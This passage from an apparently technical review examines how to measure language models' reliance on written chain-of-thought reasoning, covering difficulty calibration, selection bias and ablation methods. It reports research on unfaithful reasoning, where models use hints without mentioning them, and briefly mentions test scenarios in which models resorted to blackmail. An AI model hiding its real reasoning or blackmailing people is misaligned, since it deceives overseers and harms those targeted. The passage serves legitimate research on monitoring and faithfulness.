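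probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(ability − difficulty)))

The difference between a model's ability and an item's difficulty measures how hard the item is for that model. When the two are equal, the model is right half the time. It is right 88% of the time when its ability is 2 units above the item's difficulty, and 12% of the time when its ability is 2 units below.

The method needs a lot of data, but a researcher may not have to produce it. Kordi and colleagues collected results for between 4,354 and 5,870 models per dataset from a public leaderboard. To check the estimates, they tested models from the Qwen3 family, which they had not used for calibration. These models' accuracy fell consistently from the easiest tenth of the items to the hardest.

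Starting from nothing takes much more computation and labor. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, calibrated all 820 problems in a new benchmark on 53 test configurations, nearly all of them a model paired with a thinking level. Each configuration used about 56 million tokens before grading, and each problem took about 11 hours of expert work. Their calibration also estimates how sharply an item separates strong models from weak ones, and it treats answers lost to technical failures as missing instead of wrong.

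Giving each item a single difficulty score assumes that the order of difficulty is roughly the same for every model. If a model is unusually good at some kinds of item, some items will be in the wrong stratum for that model. The score also depends on whether the models used for calibration could reason in writing. If they could, it measures difficulty with written reasoning, which may differ from difficulty without it.

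### Generated tasks

A program can generate any number of items at a chosen difficulty, for example by setting how many numbers to add. This takes few resources, and the model cannot have memorised the answers. The researcher also sets the difficulty before running any model, so chance results cannot influence it. However, the tasks are usually artificial.

The difficulty setting a researcher chooses may not match how hard an item is for the model. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) used sentences at several levels of complexity, with questions of three difficulties about each. Without thinking, Claude correctly answered 99.2% of the easy questions about plausible sentences at the lowest level, but only 44.5% of the hard ones. Its accuracy on the hard questions was similar one level up, at 47.3%. At level 6 it was 18.0%, and thinking raised this to 58.8%. Sorting these items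 by sentence complexity alone would put very easy and very hard questions in the same group.

### Using the same trials twice

Sorting items by the model's own results can produce a false effect. Suppose a model gets each of 100 items right half the time, whether or not it reasons, so it does not rely on its reasoning. A researcher runs one no-CoT trial per item and sorts the items by the result, which gives about 50 passes and 50 failures. The researcher then runs the model with reasoning and compares the scores.

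| Items | No-CoT accuracy in the sorting trial | Accuracy with reasoning | Apparent reliance | Reliance with fresh no-CoT trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 that failed | 0% | 50% | 50 points | 0 points |
| 50 that passed | 100% | 50% | −50 points | 0 points |

If the same no-CoT trial is used both to sort the items and to score the model, the model seems to depend heavily on reasoning for "hard" items, and reasoning seems to harm it on "easy" ones. Both effects come from the sorting and disappear in a fresh no-CoT trial, where the model gets half of each group right.

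More trials reduce the error but don't remove it. With eight no-CoT trials per item, about 14 of the 100 items would have two or fewer correct answers by chance. Those items would average 22% no-CoT accuracy in the same trials, which leaves a false reliance of 28 points.

Selecting items that the model got right with reasoning has the opposite bias. If the same run is also used to measure accuracy with the computation intact, that accuracy is 100% by construction. Any ablation will then appear to reduce accuracy, because the model would have missed some of those items on a second attempt even without the ablation.

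Xu and colleagues found the same kind of error in real data. They picked 25 competition problems that Qwen3-8B had failed in all 128 attempts, then tested the same model again with no training in between. It solved 7 of them at least once, which a standard measure of self-improvement would count as gains.

The simplest remedy is to sort on one set of trials and measure the effect on another. Xu and colleagues did this with a set of 1,163 problems, chosen because the model solved each between 25% and 75% of the time in eight attempts. They then measured each problem again with 128 attempts. Average accuracy moved from 52.2% to 55.2%, and many individual problems turned out to be further from the middle of that range than they first seemed. Xu and colleagues used the new measurement as the baseline, so this drift could not be mistaken for an effect of training.

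The same idea works with prompts. Ariel and colleagues asked whether stronger models gain more from a chain of thought. The gain is accuracy with reasoning minus accuracy without it, so a chance error in the score without reasoning affects both the gain and the measure of strength. They therefore measured gain and strength with different prompt templates.

Another remedy is to use other models' errors to identify hard items. To see whether models wrote longer answers to harder questions, Ariel and colleagues scored each question by how often the other models' forced answers to it were wrong. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) tested whether questions selected this way are also hard for a new model. Its published set contains 1,696 harder questions, chosen from 2,665 using the results of a pool of models. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not in the pool, scored 72.0% on all the questions and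 59.0% on the chosen ones. The pool averaged 57.9% on the chosen questions, so they were about as hard for Qwen3.8-27B as for the models used to select them.

Measuring the effect of reasoning on fresh trials does not correct for items sorted into the wrong stratum. If half the items have a no-CoT accuracy of 90% and half 10%, and the model gets 95% right with reasoning in both groups, the true effects are 5 and 85 points. Sorting the items by a single no-CoT trial puts a tenth of each group in the wrong stratum, and fresh trials then show effects of 13 and 77 points. These estimates are unbiased for the strata as sorted, but the difference between the strata has shrunk from 80 points to 64.

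No-CoT accuracy also limits how much improvement written reasoning can show. When it is 95%, reasoning can add at most 5 percentage points. A finding that models rely on reasoning more where no-CoT accuracy is low is therefore partly true by definition. No-CoT accuracy can still identify the items that need reasoning, but a researcher testing whether reliance rises with difficulty should sort items by something other than the scores being compared, such as difficulty ratings calibrated on other models or the difficulty setting of a generated task.

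### Which computation has to be hard

Parts of a model's work can stay easy even when the question is hard. In 2025 Anthropic gave two reasoning models multiple-choice questions with hints about the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. After checking that the models used the hints, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. On average, the models mentioned the hints less often when the question was harder.

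Using the hint was easy however hard the question was, because the model only had to copy a letter, which takes no written steps. So this result may not contradict the idea that written reasoning matters more on hard items, though it seems to. The experiment also measured faithfulness, not reliance. Anthropic acknowledges that its tasks were not difficult enough to require a chain of thought, and that models might be unable to avoid mentioning their true reasoning on harder ones. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that failing to mention a hint is not enough to show that a chain is unfaithful.

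*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) measured reliance more directly by estimating how much each reasoning step changed the model's chance of reaching its answer. Most chains contained at least one step that durably changed this chance by 0.1 or more, but when the prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, most contained none. The model agreed with the suggested answer 95% of the time with the hint, compared with 37% without it. The questions were as hard as before, but the hint gave the model an easy way to reach an answer while relying less on its written steps.

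For *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, published in August 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Some stated the answer, while others required work, such as a software update note that gave the expected answer as the length of a Latin sentence plus 4,002.

To measure how hard a clue was, the researchers showed it to the model without the original question and told it to reply immediately with a number. They repeated this with 100 versions of the clue and called the share of correct replies the model's no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) credence. A clue counted as trivial if the credence was 99% or more, and as requiring a chain of thought if it was 1% or less. The three Anthropic hints that METR replicated were trivial for every model tested.

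METR had to make sure that a right answer came from the clue. One failure without the clue was not enough to show that the model needed it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered a set of hard science questions twice without clues, it missed 52 the first time and got 16 of those right the second time. METR therefore used competition problems with whole-number answers, which are hard to guess, and kept only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts. It also dropped clues that the model could not reliably solve even with reasoning.

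The researchers found only three plausibly unfaithful trajectories (complete runs of a model on a problem) among the 21,272 in which the clue required a chain of thought. A chain counted as faithful if it showed every major step of working out the clue or acknowledged using it. By the stricter standard of mentioning the clue, the models were not reliably faithful even on complex clues. The trajectories were also far from independent, because on average only about 55 clues had a credence of zero for a given model, and many of those were alike.

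This result measures faithfulness when written reasoning is necessary. It is not an ablation, because nobody removed or corrupted the reasoning in the 21,272 trajectories. The test that sorted the clues is closer to an ablation, since it compared the model's success rate with reasoning (at least 95%) to its rate without reasoning (at most 1%). METR notes a gap in that test. A model that could solve a clue in only 1% of single passes might still solve it silently while writing 1,000 tokens about something else, because each token gives it another chance. Preliminary tests with meaningless filler suggested that these extra chances had little effect.

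Accuracy without chain of thought indicates whether an item needs written steps, but it is weak evidence of whether the item needs a particular attention head or layer. A question about an obscure fact may be hard for a head that retrieves facts but require nothing from a head that tracks carries in arithmetic. Ablating a component inside the network therefore calls for items that are hard because of the work that component is supposed to do.

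### Necessity depends on the model

Dhoot, in a 2026 replication and extension of a study of Gemini models by Emmons and colleagues, measured this kind of difficulty in 11 models from six families. Each hint pointed to one of four options through a small puzzle. There were five kinds of puzzle, including letter arithmetic, multiplication of long numbers and logical elimination, each at three levels. For every model and puzzle, Dhoot calculated

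decode-necessity = accuracy with CoT − accuracy when forced to answer at once

An item's difficulty for a model is the average effect of removing written reasoning, measured on the hint alone. Accuracy with reasoning was nearly perfect almost everywhere, so the differences came from the answers models were forced to give without it. Almost every model could solve the logic puzzles immediately, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed written reasoning. Most models also needed it for the long multiplications, except Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

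Decode-necessity did not rise steadily with the puzzle's nominal level. Within each kind of puzzle, accuracy without reasoning was largely flat across the three levels. A model that could answer the simplest version without reasoning could usually answer the hardest too, and a model that failed on long numbers did no better on shorter ones.

The design of the puzzles may explain part of this. The answer to each multiplication puzzle was the remainder after dividing the product by 4, which depends only on the last two digits of each number. For a model that uses only those digits, a five-digit number is no harder than a three-digit one. That explanation does not fit the puzzles that repeated a calculation three, five or eight times, because each result depended on the one before.

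Decode-necessity is a difference between two accuracies, so guessing and missing answers can distort it. A random guess is right a quarter of the time, so the score can hardly exceed 75 points. Counting missing answers as wrong made OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b look more dependent on reasoning, because they often gave no answer when forced to reply at once. The same rule made one result for Gemini 3.5 Flash negative, because the model often ran out of tokens while reasoning.

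The difficulty of the original question still mattered. Dhoot kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least two of four attempts without a hint. This filter roughly halved how often Gemini 2.5 Flash appeared to follow the complex hints. All the hints pointed to wrong answers, so a model that did not know the answer would sometimes pick the hinted option by chance.

### Fixed benchmarks grow easier

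Difficulty depends on the model, so a fixed benchmark becomes easier as models improve. A newer model may immediately answer an item that an older model could solve only by writing out its reasoning, as Claude Opus 4.8 does with the long multiplications. The item then moves from the group that requires written reasoning to the group that the model gets right either way, so removing the reasoning has a smaller average effect.

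The average can fall even if reasoning helps the newer model as much as it helped the older one. Patel and colleagues found that turning thinking off lowered Gemma 4 31B's ability by about one unit on their scale. To illustrate, we can assume that reasoning always adds exactly one unit and apply the formula from item response theory to a single item of difficulty 0.

| Ability without and with reasoning | Accuracy without and with reasoning | Gain from reasoning |
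|---|---|---|
| −0.5 → 0.5 | 37.8% → 62.2% | 24.5 points |
| 1.5 → 2.5 | 81.8% → 92.4% | 10.7 points |
| 3.5 → 4.5 | 97.1% → 98.9% | 1.8 points |

Researchers who ran the same ablation on three generations of models would see the gain shrink from 24.5 points to 1.8 and might conclude that models had stopped relying on written reasoning. In this example, only the item's difficulty for the models changed. Real models may well come to rely less on written reasoning for some tasks, but a fixed benchmark cannot separate that change from its items becoming easier for newer models. Difficulty labels from an older model have the same problem, so researchers need to measure difficulty again for each new model.

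## Removing and corrupting written reasoning

Most ablations of written reasoning use one of four procedures. Suppose a shop has three boxes of 12 pens and five loose pens, and a model finds the total in two written steps, 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 + 5 = 41.

- In early answering, the researcher cuts the chain after some step and makes the model answer at once. If the cut comes after the first step, the model has the 36 but must add the 5 without writing anything.
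- To insert a mistake, the researcher changes a step, for example to 3 × 12 = 46, deletes everything after it and lets the model write the rest again. A separate prompt then asks for the answer.
- With filler tokens, the researcher replaces the whole chain with dots.
- In forced continuation, the researcher also corrupts a step and deletes the rest, but takes the answer from the model's own continuation instead of asking for it separately.

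Early answering measures how much the answer depends on the text after the cut, because the model cannot rewrite that text. Filler tokens separate the benefit of extra computation from the benefit of the content. Inserting a mistake and forcing a continuation both measure how much the answer depends on one step when the model can correct it. The question is still in the context, so the model can recalculate 3 × 12 and reach 41. A model can therefore need written reasoning on an item and still answer correctly despite an inserted mistake.

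### Early answering on eight tasks

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used early answering, filler tokens and inserted mistakes in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and sampled 100 chains of thought per question, averaging four sentences each. For early answering, they cut each chain after every sentence and recorded how often the model gave the same answer as with the full chain.

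Their score is the area above the curve of this share plotted against the proportion of the chain that remains. A score near 0 means the model gave its final answer even with little or none of the chain. A higher score means the answer kept changing as the model was given more of the chain.

| Task | Early-answering score | Inserted-mistake score | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
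| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88% | 90% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The mean early-answering score is about 0.15, which is seven times the score on ARC-Easy and a third of the score on AQuA, so it represents neither task well. Tasks with lower accuracy without reasoning have higher scores, with the exception of TruthfulQA.

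LogiQA shows why a gain in accuracy is a poor substitute for these scores. Reasoning raised accuracy there by only one point, but the early-answering score was the second highest. The score counts every changed answer, including changes from right to wrong and from one wrong answer to another, so questions that need the reasoning and questions harmed by it add up instead of cancelling. But on questions the model cannot solve, the reasoning may only move it from one guess to another, in which case the answer depends on text that does nothing to solve the problem.

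Lanham and colleagues also varied difficulty within a single kind of task. They had models of several sizes add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits, and recorded how often the answer was the same with and without written reasoning. Within each model, the answers matched more often on easier sums, and on the same sums they matched more often in larger models. This is better evidence about difficulty than the comparison of eight benchmarks, which also differ in subject and format.

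Filler tokens did not raise accuracy on any of the eight tasks, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning. That result may not hold for newer models, since Claude Opus 4.5 benefits from filler tokens.

In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) found that inserting mistakes into a model's written reasoning changed only 9.6% of its answers, averaged over four tasks. More than two-thirds of the corrupted chains contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. This average may understate how much the model relies on its reasoning, because the questions were easy for it. It normally got 86.0% of them right, and the effect was smallest on OpenBookQA, where it got 91.0% right.

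The same paper also shows that the effect of corrupting a model's reasoning depends on how the model organises it, as well as on question difficulty. When the model split each question into subquestions and answered them in separate contexts, mistakes in the reasoning changed 33.6% of its final answers. Organising the reasoning this way more than tripled the effect of corrupting it on the same questions.

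### Is the measure only disguised accuracy?

To compare models of different sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a simpler measure, the share of questions on which a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought. Accuracy sets a minimum for this share. If a model is right 96% of the time in both conditions, as on ARC-Easy, its answers must match on at least 92% of the questions, whatever effect the reasoning has. On AQuA, accuracy is low enough that the answers could differ on every question.

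In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison on three families of open models and found that weak models often gave matching answers because they favoured one letter, such as A. To correct for this, they divided the matching rate by the rate at which a model without a chain of thought picks the same letter after the options are shuffled. The corrected measure correlated strongly with accuracy (R² = 0.74, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship), while the original measure did not (R² = 0.025). They therefore warn against using the measure to judge faithfulness.

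The correction probably creates part of this correlation. With four options, a model that always answers correctly matches itself 100% of the time, but after shuffling it picks the same letter only about 25% of the time, so it scores 4. A model that guesses at random matches itself 25% of the time in both cases and scores 1. A model that always picks A also scores 1. The denominator falls as a model gets better at following the content of the options, which tends to raise the score as accuracy rises.

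The objection still shows that a model's reasoning need not be unfaithful just because removing it rarely changes the answer, as is commonly concluded, since reliance and faithfulness are separate questions. It also makes ranking models by this measure risky, because a more accurate model will tend to look less faithful regardless of what it writes.

Accuracy predicts how often a model gives the same right answer with and without its reasoning, but this does not overturn the finding about reliance. When the model does this on an item, it did not need the reasoning there. However, because accuracy limits the measure, the measure cannot show independently that reliance rises with difficulty. A better test would start from the same accuracy at every level of difficulty.

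### Corrupting a step in answers that were right

Jia and Mu met this condition by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in at least three written steps. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, this left 7,691 questions across GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH). They used forced continuation, corrupting a step about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through the chain. On GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. On MMLU and BBH, they used five kinds of verbal error, such as confidently asserting a wrong answer, ruling out the right one or reversing a conclusion.

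Gemma followed errors far more often on BBH than on MMLU. It followed each of the five verbal errors more often on BBH, by 12 to 24 points, so the difference does not come from using different errors. The format and the kinds of error were the same across MMLU subjects, so they cannot explain the wide spread between those subjects.

The study included two other models. The table gives the share of corrupted continuations that ended in a wrong answer, with each model's normal accuracy in brackets.

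| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Llama shows the same pattern as Gemma at lower accuracy, but accuracy alone does not explain how often corrupted steps mislead a model. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K is close to Gemma's on BBH, yet corrupted steps misled Llama 12.4% of the time and Gemma 40.9% of the time. Something about GSM8K makes errors easier to recover from, even when the benchmark is fairly hard for the model. This may be because a word problem states all the numbers, so the model can redo a step from the question.

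The DeepSeek model, a small model trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, is an exception to the pattern. Errors rarely misled it, and they misled it less often on MMLU than on GSM8K. Jia and Mu attribute the low rates to training that teaches the model to check itself. They attribute the reversed order of the two benchmarks partly to a filter that kept only answers with at least four steps, which removed many easy MMLU questions.

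The researchers corrupted only the model's visible steps, which it writes after thinking at length. By then the thinking had probably already produced an answer that the model could reuse, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if someone corrupted the thinking itself. The researchers also made the model always choose the most likely next token, which may be why it got only 38.5% on GSM8K, compared with about 85% in public tests. Its accuracy here is therefore a doubtful guide to how hard the questions are for it.

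### Difficulty and the type of error

To separate difficulty from the type of error, Jia and Mu also tested verbal errors on GSM8K and numerical errors on several harder tasks, including the multistep arithmetic questions in BBH. These are Gemma's rates of error propagation:

| | GSM8K | BBH multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical error | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal error | 6.5% | 18.6% |

Moving from GSM8K to the harder task, multistep arithmetic, raises the rate by 60.6 points with numerical errors but by only 12.1 points with verbal errors. The type of error hardly matters on GSM8K but makes a difference of 45.9 points on multistep arithmetic.

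The paper's headline statistic seems to contradict this. Jia and Mu fitted a regression to 28,584 continuations and measured how much each factor reduced the deviance, a measure of how badly a model fits yes-or-no outcomes. Difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained deviance, the type of error for 0.8%, and their interaction for 0.4%. These shares can coexist with a 45.9-point effect for several reasons.

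The regression's single average for the effect of error type hides a large effect in multistep arithmetic. The regression weights every continuation equally, and only 939 of them, about 3%, had numerical errors in that task. The effect also reverses on two other BBH tasks, where numerical errors misled Gemma less often than verbal ones, by 3.8 points on boolean expressions and 8.0 on counting objects.

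The researchers coded difficulty in four levels: GSM8K, MMLU, most of BBH, and BBH multistep arithmetic. The top level contained only numerical errors, which implies that the 612 continuations with verbal errors on the same arithmetic questions went into the level below. The regression then attributes much of the 45.9-point gap to difficulty, although both groups of continuations come from the same task.

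Finally, 98.8% is a share of the variation the regression explains, not of all the variation. A rough calculation from the reported error rates suggests that difficulty, type and their interaction together explain only about 11% of the total deviance between continuations.

Jia and Mu checked whether the order of entering the factors was responsible, but entering difficulty first changed the shares only to 96.7% and 2.9%. That check does not address the coding of the top level. Compared with the regression, the table supports the narrower claim that difficulty matters a great deal when the error corrupts something the model is about to use, and much less otherwise.

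### Disputed labels on the hardest dataset

The size of the gradient also depends on whether the software scored the answers correctly. Jia and Mu had two people label 500 of Gemma's continuations without seeing the automatic labels. The annotators agreed with each other on every right-or-wrong judgement. They agreed with the automatic labels on all of those judgements for GSM8K and MMLU, and on 89.7% of them for BBH.

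In every disagreement on BBH, the automatic rule had wrongly counted a continuation as following the error. Of 35 continuations it had counted this way, 14 had reached the right answer. In most of the disputed cases, the software had mistaken a stray letter "A" in the text for the answer. If 40% of such counts were wrong across all of BBH, the rate of following the error would fall from 40.9% to about 24.5%, slightly above the 22.3% on MMLU.

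A small random sample is consistent with this. The annotators found that 6 of 25 BBH continuations ended wrong, while the paper had counted 11. They found 4 of 27 on MMLU, compared with the paper's 5, and none of 8 on GSM8K. The order of the datasets is unchanged, but with so few items the gap between BBH and MMLU could easily be due to chance.

The faulty scoring may also explain some of the most extreme rates within BBH, such as 96.8% on geometric shape questions, because the disputed answers were all words or option letters. It does not affect multistep arithmetic, whose answers are whole numbers. The differences within MMLU are the strongest evidence for the gradient, as Jia and Mu conclude.

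They also divided the right answers into those that openly corrected the error and those that silently ignored it. This division is much less reliable. The silent share ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% across four versions of the instructions given to the language model that labelled the answers.

### Where in the chain the error falls

Corrupting a step has less effect the later it comes in the chain. In Gemma's continuations, errors propagated 33.5% of the time when they came a quarter of the way through, 27.4% when they came halfway and 22.5% when they came three-quarters of the way. This is partly because the text above a late error already contains most of the correct work. A late step is therefore like an easy item, and a study that corrupts only late steps will tend to find little reliance on the written reasoning.

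Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) examined this decline in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and measured the model's margin when it had to answer immediately. Their measure is the percentage of the original margin that the model loses:

loss = 100 × (margin with the intact chain − margin with the corrupted chain) / |margin with the intact chain|

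If the margin falls from 6 to 3, the loss is 50%, and if the margin falls below zero, the loss exceeds 100%. A negative loss means the model became more confident in the right answer.

They report that the loss usually peaks 70% to 85% of the way through the chain and that later steps have little or negative influence. They call the peak the reasoning horizon and suggest that researchers could cut the text beyond it.

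Ye and colleagues' own results are less uniform. Across three models and three tasks, the peak ranges from step 5 of 8, or 63% of the way through, to the last of 16 steps. For two of the models, the peak comes at the end on PrOntoQA, a test of logical deduction, so those results show no decay. Everything after a peak is lower by definition. Ye and colleagues also acknowledge that when the chain is cut, a small loss at a late step may mean either that the step did not matter or that the earlier steps were already enough.

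The loss grows over most of the chain before it falls, unlike Gemma's rate of error propagation in the forced continuations. In those continuations, the model can write as much as it likes after the error, but here it must answer at once. A wrong statement just before the answer may do particular damage when the model has no room to correct it.

How difficult a task is for the model does not explain all of these results either. With its reasoning intact, Gemma-2-9B answered 99.0% of PrOntoQA questions correctly, and corrupting and cutting that reasoning increased its margin by 52.5%. DeepSeek-Coder answered 100% correctly but lost 84.3% of its margin under the same intervention. Only DeepSeek-Coder relied on its reasoning to stay confident, although the questions were easy for both models when they could reason.

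### Surviving an error by writing more

Jia and Mu call reasoning on easy tasks decorative because Gemma still answered GSM8K problems correctly about 96% of the time after a corrupted step. They suggest that the model uses arithmetic shortcuts instead of the written step.

Other evidence makes this unlikely for GSM8K as a whole. Ariel and colleagues found that models forced to answer GSM8K questions immediately were right only about a quarter of the time. Ye and colleagues tested the same Gemma model on GSM8K and found that corrupting and cutting the chain removed 61.5% of its margin on average. A loss of that size can still leave many answers right, so it is not directly comparable with an error rate of 3.9%, but it suggests that the intact steps were contributing to the answer.

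The simplest explanation is that Gemma replaces the corrupted step with new written reasoning. After a false "3 × 12 = 46", it can write "36 + 5 = 41" and finish correctly. Forced continuation therefore understates reliance on written reasoning wherever the model can rebuild a step from the question, and GSM8K has many such steps. The 3.9% rate shows that Gemma rarely depends on one particular sentence when it is allowed to write a replacement.

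A model can recover from disrupted reasoning by writing more, which accuracy doesn't measure. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) disturbed the reasoning of nine models at five points and let each continue eight times. Most models usually still got the right answer. But when an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph replaced a step, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B wrote on average 124% more than it had originally, compared with 9% more after a wrong step.

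These results also come from problems that were relatively easy for the models tested. Von Recum and colleagues kept only problems that every model had solved, so that errors would come from the disturbance and not from lack of ability. Their mathematics problems come from competitions, but the filter favours those that even the weakest model could solve. High recovery rates on such problems are weak evidence of what happens near the limit of a model's ability.

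### Are hard items merely fragile?

The gradient could arise without any extra reliance. A model may barely solve a hard item, so almost any interruption could send it down a path that fails. The wrong answer would then show that the model recovers poorly, but not that it used the corrupted step in the undisturbed run.

Gemma's results on MMLU fit this objection surprisingly well. For each subject, the table shows the share of questions Gemma normally gets wrong and the share of its right answers that became wrong after a step was corrupted.

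| MMLU subject | Normally wrong | Wrong after a corrupted step |
|---|---|---|
| High-school psychology | 7% | 7.5% |
| High-school geography | 10% | 9.8% |
| High-school chemistry | 31% | 30.6% |
| Electrical engineering | 40% | 25.8% |
| College computer science | 45% | 42.1% |
| Formal logic | 52% | 40.7% |
| College mathematics | 64% | 52.2% |

The two columns would be the same if the disturbance only made Gemma attempt each question afresh and all questions in a subject were equally hard. They are nearly the same in several subjects.

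Questions within a subject are not equally hard, however, and Jia and Mu tested only those that Gemma had already answered correctly. A fresh attempt at those questions should fail less often than the first column suggests. If the chance of success averages μ across the questions, with variance *v*, the share of failures on a second attempt at questions solved once is

1 − μ − *v*/μ

On BBH, where μ is 0.579, this could range from 0, if Gemma always solves some questions and never solves the others, to 42.1%, if all questions are equally hard. With a standard deviation of 0.3, it would be 26.6%, leaving 14.3 of the observed 40.9 points for the error itself. The same assumption leaves 9.1 points on MMLU and 0.8 on GSM8K. The gradient across the three benchmarks would remain but be much smaller.

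Keeping only right answers makes this problem worse on hard items, because more of the right answers there are lucky guesses. Suppose Gemma knows the answer to some questions and guesses among four options on the rest. Its accuracy of 36% in college mathematics would then mean that about 59% of its right answers were guesses, compared with about 3% in high-school psychology. A guess can easily change after any disturbance. Jia and Mu argue that their filter biases every level of difficulty in the same direction, so the gradient remains. But the bias is probably larger on harder items, which would make the gradient too steep.

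The obvious control is to cut the chain at the same place, leave the step intact and let the model continue. Any wrong answers it then gives cannot be due to the corruption. If 25% of answers are wrong after an intact step and 41% after a corrupted one, the corruption accounts for 16 percentage points. Jia and Mu do not report this control. They compare each corrupted continuation only with the original correct answer.

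The control would need a small change in their setting because they made the models always pick the most likely next token. Continuing from an intact step would mostly reproduce the original answer word for word, so the failure rate would be close to zero even for a very fragile item. A useful control would sample several continuations from both the intact and the corrupted prefix. Another option is to make a harmless edit to the step, such as rewording it, and compare the damage with that from a real error.

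In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) use repeated sampling in this way. To measure a sentence's effect, they keep everything before it, generate the rest 100 times and see how the answers change when the new sentence has a different meaning. They also check whether the removed idea reappears later, because models often restate deleted ideas.

Their results show that hand-written edits can be misleading. In scenarios where models could resort to blackmail, inserting sentences written by a person or taken from another context had almost no effect on behaviour, but sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point sometimes eliminated the blackmail. On mathematics problems, though, the models carried on as if nothing had been inserted after only 9.2% of hand-written sentences, compared with 32.3% of their own. Planted errors may therefore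 understate the influence of reasoning in one domain but not in another.

An edit meant to be harmless can lower a reasoning model's accuracy even if it introduces no error. Von Recum and colleagues found that rewording the reasoning written so far, without changing its meaning, lowered accuracy more consistently than inserting false statements did. The rewording removed expressions of doubt such as "wait", and the models then checked themselves less. Lanham and colleagues had found that rewording made almost no difference to their 2023 model.

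von Recum and colleagues also let one model finish another's disturbed reasoning. When a model with 1.5 billion parameters continued its own chains, most of its attempts were right on 65.3% of the problems. When it continued chains from the much stronger QwQ-32B, the figure was almost the same, 67.1%. QwQ-32B succeeded on 97.1% of the small model's chains. Recovery depended mostly on the ability of the model that had to do the recovering, which supports the view that fragility explains part of any difference between strong and weak models, or between easy and hard items.

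Still, fragility does not fully explain the results. In multistep arithmetic, numerical errors misled Gemma 64.5% of the time, compared with 18.6% for verbal errors in the same questions. If any disturbance were enough, these rates should be similar. The content of the error mattered, and it mattered most when the next step was likely to use the corrupted number. Even without an uncorrupted control, this difference is good evidence that, on these problems, Gemma calculates with the numbers it has written.

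A second test by Jia and Mu is less informative than they suggest. They varied the size of the numerical error and found that adding 1 to a number misled Gemma on multistep arithmetic about as often as more than doubling it (68.1% and 64.5%). They take this as evidence that the model doesn't generally collapse on hard items. But every version put a wrong number into the calculation, and a fragile model could fail equally often with every version. They also found that wrong answers reused more words from the corrupted step than right answers did, though on BBH the shares were only 1.7% and 0.8%.

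In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers gave a model the description of one decision with reasoning copied from another that had led to a different action. They compared 396 of these conflicting pairs with a matched control of 396 pairs in which the description and reasoning agreed. Late in the reasoning, the model chose the action that the reasoning pointed to in 98.5% of the matching pairs, so the procedure itself caused few failures. In the conflicting pairs, it still followed the reasoning 68.9% of the time. These answers moved towards a particular alternative, which is much harder to explain as general confusion.

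Arithmetic allows an equally specific check. After "3 × 12 = 46", a model that uses the false number should answer 51. If it answers 38, the error probably just disrupted it. Jia and Mu count both answers as error propagation. Counting only the answers that follow from the planted error, at each level of difficulty, would better estimate how often the model was using the step.

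## Removing layers and weights

Researchers can also leave the written reasoning alone and remove part of the network that produces it. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted about 40% of the 80 layers of the open-weight model Llama-2-70B with little effect on its MMLU accuracy. Its accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag fell as soon as they deleted any layers.

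Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, deleting a block of layers should do little damage if the block barely changed the vector passing through it. Gromov and colleagues therefore measured the angle between the vector before the block and the vector after it:

distance = arccos(cosine similarity of the two vectors) / π

A distance of 0 means the block didn't change the vector's direction, and 0.5 means the two vectors are at right angles. The researchers deleted the block with the smallest distance, which was usually in the deeper part of the network. They then "healed" the model by training it briefly on ordinary web text so the remaining layers could adjust to one another.

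After healing, MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat until 45% to 55% of the layers were gone in the Llama-2 models, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models. It then dropped abruptly to about 25%, the score for guessing. The models' loss on web text, however, rose steadily with each deletion. The earlier deletions may therefore have shrunk the margins on MMLU without changing the answers, but web text and exam questions differ enough that only measuring those margins could settle this.

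### The method of removal

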